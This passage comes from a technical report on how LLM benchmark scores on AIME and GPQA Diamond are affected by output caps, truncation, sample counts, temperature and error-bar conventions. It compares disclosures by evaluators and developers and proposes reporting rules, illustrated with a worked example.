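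These findings do not contradict the re-tests on AIME, which covered small models, mostly from research teams, some of whom reported few samples. A single AIME run has about twice the sampling noise of a GPQA Diamond run, so a lucky result or a choice among several runs can raise an AIME score much more than a GPQA Diamond score. Epoch AI's test could also have missed a gap of 5 or 6 points, like DeepScaleR's, but it would almost certainly have detected one like Open-RS3's.

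### Caps, sample counts and other causes

Output caps do not explain the gaps for Open-RS3, STILL-3 and DeepScaleR in Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-test, because the re-test used the same 32,768-token cap that the researchers list for the original evaluations. The original caps were much lower for LIMR (3,072 tokens) and the Oat-Zero models (3,000). The re-test raised both to 4,096, so the change in cap could have contributed to any difference in their scores.

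The number of samples more plausibly explains some of the AIME gaps. STILL-3's developers used five samples per problem, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points. But the model's published score was 7.9 points above Tu and colleagues' average, or about three standard errors of the difference, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Selection, prompts or other settings probably contributed. The clearest cases of truncation are still those that Epoch AI traced to providers' limits.

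Most discrepancies are harder to trace. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. These differences usually can't be explained because information about the settings is missing.

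Scores on a small test can often differ by several points even when the settings are identical. If single runs of a model on AIME had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, two organisations that each ran it once with the same settings would get scores more than 5 points apart about half the time. On a test with thousands of questions, a gap that large would almost certainly have a cause other than random variation between runs.

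## What laboratories and evaluators disclose, and rules for reporting

Two organisations can find the cause of a difference between their scores only if both publish their settings. Most organisations publish some of their settings. They report the number of samples and the temperature fairly often, the output cap less often, and the truncation rate rarely.

### Settings in early 2025

Hochlehnert and colleagues listed the settings developers used to test 21 open reasoning models on AIME 2024. Seventeen models had an output cap of 32,768 tokens, two had 3,000 and one had 3,072. The developers took 64 samples per problem for seven models, one sample for three, and between four and 32 for ten. For one model, neither setting is listed. Results are usually labelled pass@1 whether they come from one sample or 64.

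Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7. The two s1.1 models had 64 samples at temperature 0, where repeated answers tend to be nearly identical, so the extra samples probably added little precision.

DeepSeek tested its distilled models with 64 samples, a temperature of 0.6 and a cap of 32,768 tokens. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), which describes a 32-billion-parameter model, used the same number of samples and temperature but raised the cap to 49,152. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, also uses a temperature of 0.6 and cites DeepSeek's report for it. It mentions taking multiple samples on small tests such as AIME, but its description of the general settings does not give the number.

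### What independent evaluators state

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the output cap by type of model. Non-reasoning models may write up to 16,384 tokens, or fewer if their own limit is lower. Reasoning models may write as much as their developers allow. The temperature is 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value.

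Artificial Analysis asked each AIME 2025 question ten times. It does not state how many times it ran GPQA Diamond, but the 96.3% it reports for GPT-6 Astra must be an average of at least three runs. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the nearest scores possible from one run are 96.0% (190 correct) and 96.5% (191 correct), and the only other score between them that two runs can average is 96.2%.

Evaluators also use different error bars. Epoch AI shows one standard error on each side of the score, a range that covers the right value about 68% of the time. Its result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 55% ± 3, would be 55% ± 6 as a 95% interval. Balunovic and colleagues calculate MathArena's intervals as though all four answers to every question were independent. For GPT-5's 95.0% on AIME 2025, this gives a 95% interval of about ±3.9 points. As shown earlier, such an interval is too wide when the score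 is used to estimate accuracy on these 30 problems alone, and too narrow when it is used to estimate accuracy on similar problems in general.

A third kind of error bar, the standard deviation across runs, appears in research papers. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports it for AIME scores over eight runs. One small model scored 0.4 ± 1.2 on AIME 2025 before extra training and 4.2 ± 3.5 after it. The gain is 2.9 standard errors, so it is less doubtful than the overlap between the two standard-deviation ranges suggests. The paper's GPQA scores have no error bars. A larger model gained 2.5 points on 448 GPQA questions, but sampling noise alone could reach 3.2 points if each score came from one run.

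If eight runs have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, an evaluator could report error bars of ±5.5 for the standard deviation, ±1.9 for the standard error or ±3.8 for the 95% confidence interval.

Vals AI's *AIME Benchmark* describes eight runs on each year's exam and gives the prompt, but doesn't report an output-length cap, temperature or error bar. Daras and colleagues followed OLMo 3's evaluation setup and stated a cap. The table also includes two reports from DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

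| Source | Date | Output cap (tokens) | Samples per question | Temperature | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | 2025 | Not stated | 8 on AIME | Not stated | Not stated |
| Balunovic and colleagues | 2025 | As the developer recommends | 4 | As the developer recommends | Interval from pooled answers |
| Epoch AI | Undated | Not stated | 16 on GPQA Diamond and a mock AIME | Provider's default | One standard error |
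| Daras and colleagues | 2026 | 16,384 | 32 on AIME, 1 on GPQA | 0.6 | Sampling standard error on AIME |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | June 2026 | Context window of 8K, 128K or 384K, depending on mode | Not stated | 1.0 | None |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | September 2026 | Not stated for GPQA Diamond | Not stated | 1.0 | None |
| Artificial Analysis | November 2026 | 16,384 without reasoning, developer's maximum with it | 10 on AIME 2025, at least 3 on GPQA Diamond | 0 without reasoning, 0.6 with it | Not stated |

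### What DeepSeek's reports leave open

DeepSeek's September report gives DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 90.9% on GPQA Diamond and the older V4-Flash 89.9%, and calls this "steady improvements". The difference is two questions. Sampling noise in that difference could be as high as 3.0 points if each score came from one run, or at most 0.7 if each were an average of 16 runs.

DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond scores for its own models suggest single runs. The three scores, 90.9%, 89.9% and 92.4%, match exactly 180, 178 and 183 correct answers out of 198. If they were averages over many runs, all three would match whole numbers of correct answers less than 1% of the time. The 88.1% and 90.1% in the June report cannot come from single runs, so DeepSeek seems to have averaged several runs for that report.

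The older models' scores also changed between the two reports. V4-Flash at its highest effort rose from 88.1% to 89.9%, and V4-Pro from 90.1% to 92.4%. Both changes are larger than the gain DeepSeek describes for the new model. On Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, V4-Pro rose from 38.3% to 65.3%, which is far too large a change to be noise. DeepSeek may have tested updated models, a revised set of problems or different settings.

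In the June report, the cap also rises with the amount of reasoning. DeepSeek gave its models a context window of 8K tokens with reasoning off, 128K at high effort and 384K at maximum effort. With reasoning off, the small Flash model scored 40.8% on a 2026 mathematics tournament and the larger Pro model scored 31.7%. Pro may have written longer solutions and run out of room more often, or it may have been worse at these problems without reasoning. Truncation rates for the two models would show which explanation is more likely.

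Elsewhere in its September report, DeepSeek treats scores for its base models, which have had only the first stage of training, as equal if they differ by 0.3 points or less. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, so under this rule solving one more problem is enough to put one model ahead of another.

### Settings in research papers

Output caps for AIME still varied by a factor of eight in 2026. *N-GRPO* (2026), which tests a training method, uses a cap of 8,192 tokens to match the limit during training. *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026) uses 16,384 with reasoning on, *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses 32,768, and *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) uses 65,536.

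For some models, a cap of 16,384 tokens is too low. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports the average answer length beside each score. One version of OLMo-3-7B averaged between 20,800 and 22,500 tokens on the AIME tests of 2024, 2025 and 2026, so that cap would cut off many answers the model could otherwise finish. Another version averaged only about 8,000 tokens, so evaluators can't tell which cap is enough from the model family alone.

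Caps can differ even within one comparison. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) set a general cap of 32,768 tokens but limited DeepSeek-R1 to about 16,000 and QwQ-plus, another reasoning model, to about 8,000. *OPMD* (2026), in which small models learn from larger "teacher" models, set the cap on AMC problems at 7,168 tokens for students of one teacher and 31,000 for the rest.

Scores copied from other papers add to the problem because they may come from runs with different caps. *Weaken to Strengthen* (2026) ran its own models with a cap of 40,960 tokens and took rivals' scores from other papers. The rivals' mathematics scores came from runs with a similar cap of 38,912, but some of their programming scores came from runs with a cap of 16,384 and a different temperature. The paper states all of this, so a reader can see that the mathematics comparison is more reliable than the programming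 one.

A reply can also end before the cap because of a *stop string*, text that makes the software end the reply as soon as the model writes it. Evaluators introduced stop strings for base models, which tend to answer a question and then invent another. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes an AIME configuration that stops at "Question:". *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models* removed such strings because it found that models can also write them in the middle of their reasoning. A reply that stops this way may be far below the cap, so a count of replies that reached the cap would not include it.

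The EngGPT2 configuration also sets eight repeats at temperature 0. If the repeats are nearly identical, pass@8 is close to avg@8. Temperature 0 can also lower scores. The OLMo 3 team found that its reasoning models "degenerate quickly" at low temperatures.

Some papers report how answers ended. *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) reports avg@12, pass@12 and the share of answers that ended in a repeating loop. That share helps readers judge whether a higher cap would raise the score.

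Even a test's name may not identify the set of questions used. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) lists 83 questions in its version of AMC 2023, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues' version has 40. The table gives AIME settings from papers that state all three.

| Source | Date | Output cap (tokens) | Samples per problem | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AM-Thinking-v1* | May 2025 | 49,152 | 64 | 0.6 |
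| *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B* | May 2026 | 32,768 | 8 | 0 |
| *When Clipping Reverses Correction* | September 2026 | 38,912 | 12 | 0.6 |
| *Teaching a Moving Student* | September 2026 | 32,768 | 32 | 1.0 |
| *Rationally Linearized MLPs* | October 2026 | 16,384 | 16 | 0.6 |
| *Rethinking GRPO* | October 2026 | 32,768 | 8 | 0.6 |
| *OPMD* | October 2026 | 31,000 | 16 | 0.7 |
| *Weaken to Strengthen* | October 2026 | 40,960 | 32 | 0.6 |

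### After AIME saturated

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one score, its Intelligence Index. In August 2025 it replaced AIME 2024 with AIME 2025. It dropped AIME 2025 in January 2026 and GPQA Diamond in September, although it still runs GPQA Diamond separately on new models. Similarly, DeepSeek's June 2026 report has no AIME scores and uses the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, on which V4-Pro already scored 95.2%. Its September report omits that tournament too and keeps only Apex for competition mathematics.

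Version 5.0 of the index, from October 2026, has nine tests, and Artificial Analysis runs each task one to five times. Smaller tests generally get more runs. A set of 40 hard physics problems gets five, the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 get three, and a set of 1,000 academic questions gets one. The exception is a test of long office projects, whose 91 tasks get one run each. An agent may take up to 500 turns on each of those tasks, so cost is a likely reason.

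With these numbers of runs, sampling noise is about as large as it was on older tests. Three runs of 66 tasks produce 198 results, as many as one run of GPQA Diamond, so the sampling noise can also reach 3.6 points. For the 1,000 academic questions, it is at most 1.6 points.

Artificial Analysis has also changed its limits. In June 2026 it replaced the index's version of Terminal-Bench, which limited each attempt to 1 million input tokens, with one that had no token limit and allowed more turns. It reports that the new limits on turns and time mostly stopped models that were already stuck in a loop. In September it raised the time limit for running programs in a coding test from 60 seconds to 300 and regraded the answers, because the old limit had failed programs that were slow but correct.

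### Which cap is fair

Evaluators disagree about how to set the cap when some models write much more than others. To make scores comparable, Hochlehnert and colleagues gave nearly all the models they tested the same 32,768 tokens, although DeepSeek's distilled models can handle up to 131,072.

The best argument for a common cap is that tokens cost money and take time to generate. A user who pays per token is better off with a model that solves a problem in 10,000 tokens than with one that needs 40,000. A common cap is also easy for other evaluators to reproduce, and it prevents a developer from raising a score by letting the model write for longer.

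Models run under the same cap can still cost different amounts, because a cap affects only the longest answers and developers charge different prices per token. In MathArena's tests, one run of a competition cost an average of $4.83 with GPT-5, which scored 91.3% on average, and $0.18 with Grok 4 Fast, which scored 90.6%. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so 16,384 tokens hold more text for some than for others. If a cap cuts off many answers, the ranking may mostly reflect which models write shorter answers.

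Artificial Analysis takes the other approach for reasoning models and allows each one its developer's maximum output length. The argument is that a person whose answer is cut off can usually raise the limit and try again, so an answer that the evaluator cut off is poor evidence of what the model can do.

Setting each model's output cap at its developer's maximum gives models different allowances. A model allowed 128,000 tokens can outscore one limited to 32,000 by working longer, and readers cannot tell this from the score alone. Artificial Analysis lists identical test conditions among its principles, but its output cap varies by model and changes whenever a developer revises the maximum. It partly addresses this by publishing the tokens, cost and time per task beside each GPQA Diamond score.

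A model's own maximum can also be very low. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports a general limit of 32,768 tokens for open models but 4,096 for OLMo 2 models, which cannot handle more. If an OLMo 2 model runs out of room, its lower score reflects a real limit of the model but does not show how well it would reason with a longer context window.

A third approach is to publish a curve of score against tokens. Readers can then choose the point that matches their budget and see whether two models swap ranks as the budget changes. Like Chen, *Teaching a Moving Student* scores one set of answers at several caps, from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. This also works when a provider hides the model's reasoning, as long as the provider reports how many tokens each answer used.

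This method's weakness is that the model does not adapt its output to the lower cap. A person limited to 4,096 tokens would choose a lower effort setting, and the model might then finish within the cap. The curve can therefore understate how well a model can perform under a low cap.

Running the model at several effort levels avoids this, but requires new answers at each level. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) covers up to five levels per model, with ten attempts at each AIME 2026 problem and four at each GPQA Diamond question. A model run at all five levels generates 1,500 answers on AIME and 3,960 on GPQA Diamond.

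Effort levels are also hard to match between models. In that study, "high" was the fourth of five settings for GPT-5.6 (none to "xhigh") but the second of three for Kimi K3 (low, high and max). *The Price of Thinking* calls effort "model-specific" in its subtitle.

DeepSeek's training method shows why. During training, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash receives a reward for good answers, and DeepSeek subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of reasoning tokens. The size of the penalty per token is

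k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min)/τ),

where b is the requested effort, from 1 to 100, b_min is the lowest effort used in training, k₀ is the penalty at that effort, and τ sets how quickly the penalty falls. Raising b by τ cuts the penalty to about 37% of its previous size. The public settings low, high and max correspond to 50, 75 and 100. These numbers reflect DeepSeek's choice of penalty, so an effort of 50 does not mean half as many tokens as 100, and another company's "low" may allow a very different amount of reasoning.

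A curve also doesn't give the single ranking that many readers want from a leaderboard. The truncation rate can show these readers whether the choice of cap matters. If a common cap cuts off almost no answers from any model, raising it to each model's own maximum would barely change the scores. If it cuts off many answers from one model, the evaluator should say whether the score is meant to measure ability or success within a token budget.

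### Rules for reporting

An evaluator should report both the cap and the truncation rate, because neither is enough alone. A cap of 16,384 tokens may cut off no answers from one model and a quarter of those from another. The truncation rate should include replies cut short by a provider's own limit, a time limit or a stop string.

The evaluator should also explain how the program marked unfinished answers. On GPQA Diamond, Artificial Analysis first looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If that fails, it tries eight looser patterns, including a letter followed by a bracket. An unfinished reply that was still discussing option B could match one of these and be marked correct by luck. The program for *The Price of Thinking* accepts only an explicit final answer, so an unfinished reply would normally score zero.

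Evaluators should raise the cap and repeat the test if the truncation rate is large compared with the difference they want to measure and the truncated replies are not just loops. For example, a 5-point lead could be due to a truncation rate of 10% but cannot be due to one of 1%.

The repeat should cover every question, including those the model finished the first time. Rerunning only the answers that were cut off makes the score too high. Suppose a model finishes 80% of its attempts at a question and gets 90% of those right, and would get half of the remaining attempts right under a higher cap. Its correct score under the higher cap is 82%. If the evaluator keeps the finished attempts and reruns only the others, the expected score is 72% plus 82% of the remaining 20%, or 88.4%. The score rises because some of the long attempts are replaced by short ones, which are more often right. Continuing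 the original replies from where they stopped would avoid this.

A report should state the number of samples and how they were combined. The labels avg@1 and avg@64 are clearer than pass@1, which can mean either a single sample's score or an average over 64. A majority vote needs its own label. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests, each with a different seed. The evaluator should choose the number of runs before seeing the scores, or follow a fixed rule for adding more.

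Evaluators should report temperature, top-p, effort level and prompt because they can change the expected score. They cannot always use the same temperature for every model. *From Abstract to Contextual* used temperature 0 for most commercial models, but the available versions of GPT-5 and o1-mini accepted only 1.0. Evaluators should also state the test version and, for multiple-choice questions, how the order of the options was set.

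A report should state whether each error bar is a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval, and whether it covers only sampling noise or also the choice of questions. An evaluator with room for only one bar should choose the one that fits the claim.

Evaluators should compare models question by question, as Miller and Wang recommend. MathArena already uses a paired permutation test to rank models. The test repeatedly swaps two models' results on randomly chosen questions and counts how often the resulting score difference is at least as large as the observed one. If this rarely happens, chance is an unlikely explanation for the lead.

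Readers can make such comparisons themselves if the evaluator publishes each model's marks on every question. Epoch AI also publishes the full replies and token counts for most of its tests. To keep the replies out of training data, it makes visitors pass a check that blocks automated programs. It withholds the replies for one mathematics test because of a copyright dispute. A table of each answer's mark and length would avoid both problems and still allow paired comparisons and curves of score against tokens.

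### A complete example

Suppose an evaluator tests model A on AIME 2025 and gets 346 correct answers out of 480. A short report could read "72.1% on AIME 2025 (avg@16, cap 32,768 tokens, 2.5% truncated, ±2.7 points from sampling noise at 95% confidence)." The full report would give the details in the table.

| Item | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Test | AIME 2025, both papers, 30 problems |
| Score | 72.1%, the average of 16 samples per problem with different seeds |
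| Output cap | 32,768 tokens, including reasoning |
| Truncation | 12 of 480 answers (2.5%), all marked wrong, 5 of them loops |
| Average length | 11,000 tokens |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, high effort |
| 95% interval, these problems | ±2.7 points |
| 95% interval, similar problems | ±12.2 points |
| Same answers with a cap of 16,384 | 64.6%, with 17.5% truncated |
| Lead over model B, same settings | 6.0 points |
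| 95% interval for the lead, these problems | ±3.9 points |
| 95% interval for the lead, similar problems | ±8.2 points |
| Data | Prompt, and the mark and length of every answer |

The truncated answers could add at most 2.5 points, so with no cap this set of answers would score between 72.1% and 74.6%. If the five looping answers would never have ended, the upper limit is 73.5%. The line for the lower cap shows that stopping at 16,384 tokens would have lowered the score by 7.5 points, because 36 of the 84 answers longer than that were correct.

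Model A is better than model B on these 30 problems, since its lead is larger than 3.9 points. It may not be better on new problems of the same kind, because the lead is smaller than 8.2 points. If the output-length cap cut off nine of B's 480 answers and all nine would have been right, the lead would fall to 4.2 points, which is still above 3.9.

### What the rules cost

Most of these rules take almost no extra work to follow. The software already records how each reply ended, how long it was and whether it was right, so the evaluator only has to tally and publish the results. The evaluator can also calculate both kinds of interval from the existing answers, as long as there are at least two samples per question.

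Raising the cap adds relatively few tokens, because only long answers use the extra room. In the example, 84 answers passed 16,384 tokens, and each could use at most another 16,384, so the higher cap accounts for at most 1.4 million of the test's 5.3 million tokens. Doubling the number of samples would add another 5.3 million.

Repeated runs are the main expense. At MathArena's average prices, ten runs of a competition would cost about $48 with GPT-5, $91 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $2 with Grok 4 Fast. Sixty-four runs would cost about $309, $582 and $12, respectively. Balunovic and colleagues spent about $2,000 on more than 50 models, mostly with four answers per question. Ten answers per question would have cost roughly $5,000, and 64 roughly $32,000.

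GPQA Diamond is more expensive to run than AIME because it has more questions. At the answer lengths Vals AI measured for GPT-5, 16 runs of GPQA Diamond use as many tokens as about 85 runs of AIME. Epoch AI says evaluators usually average between eight and 32 runs of GPQA Diamond, but it used four to save money when comparing providers.

An evaluator with a small budget can still follow the rules by taking fewer samples and reporting a wider error bar. Readers learn more from four runs reported with the cap, truncation rate and interval than from 64 runs labelled only pass@1. Lowering the cap to fit more runs into the budget is usually a poor choice, because it may add an error that readers cannot see in order to reduce sampling error, which they can estimate.
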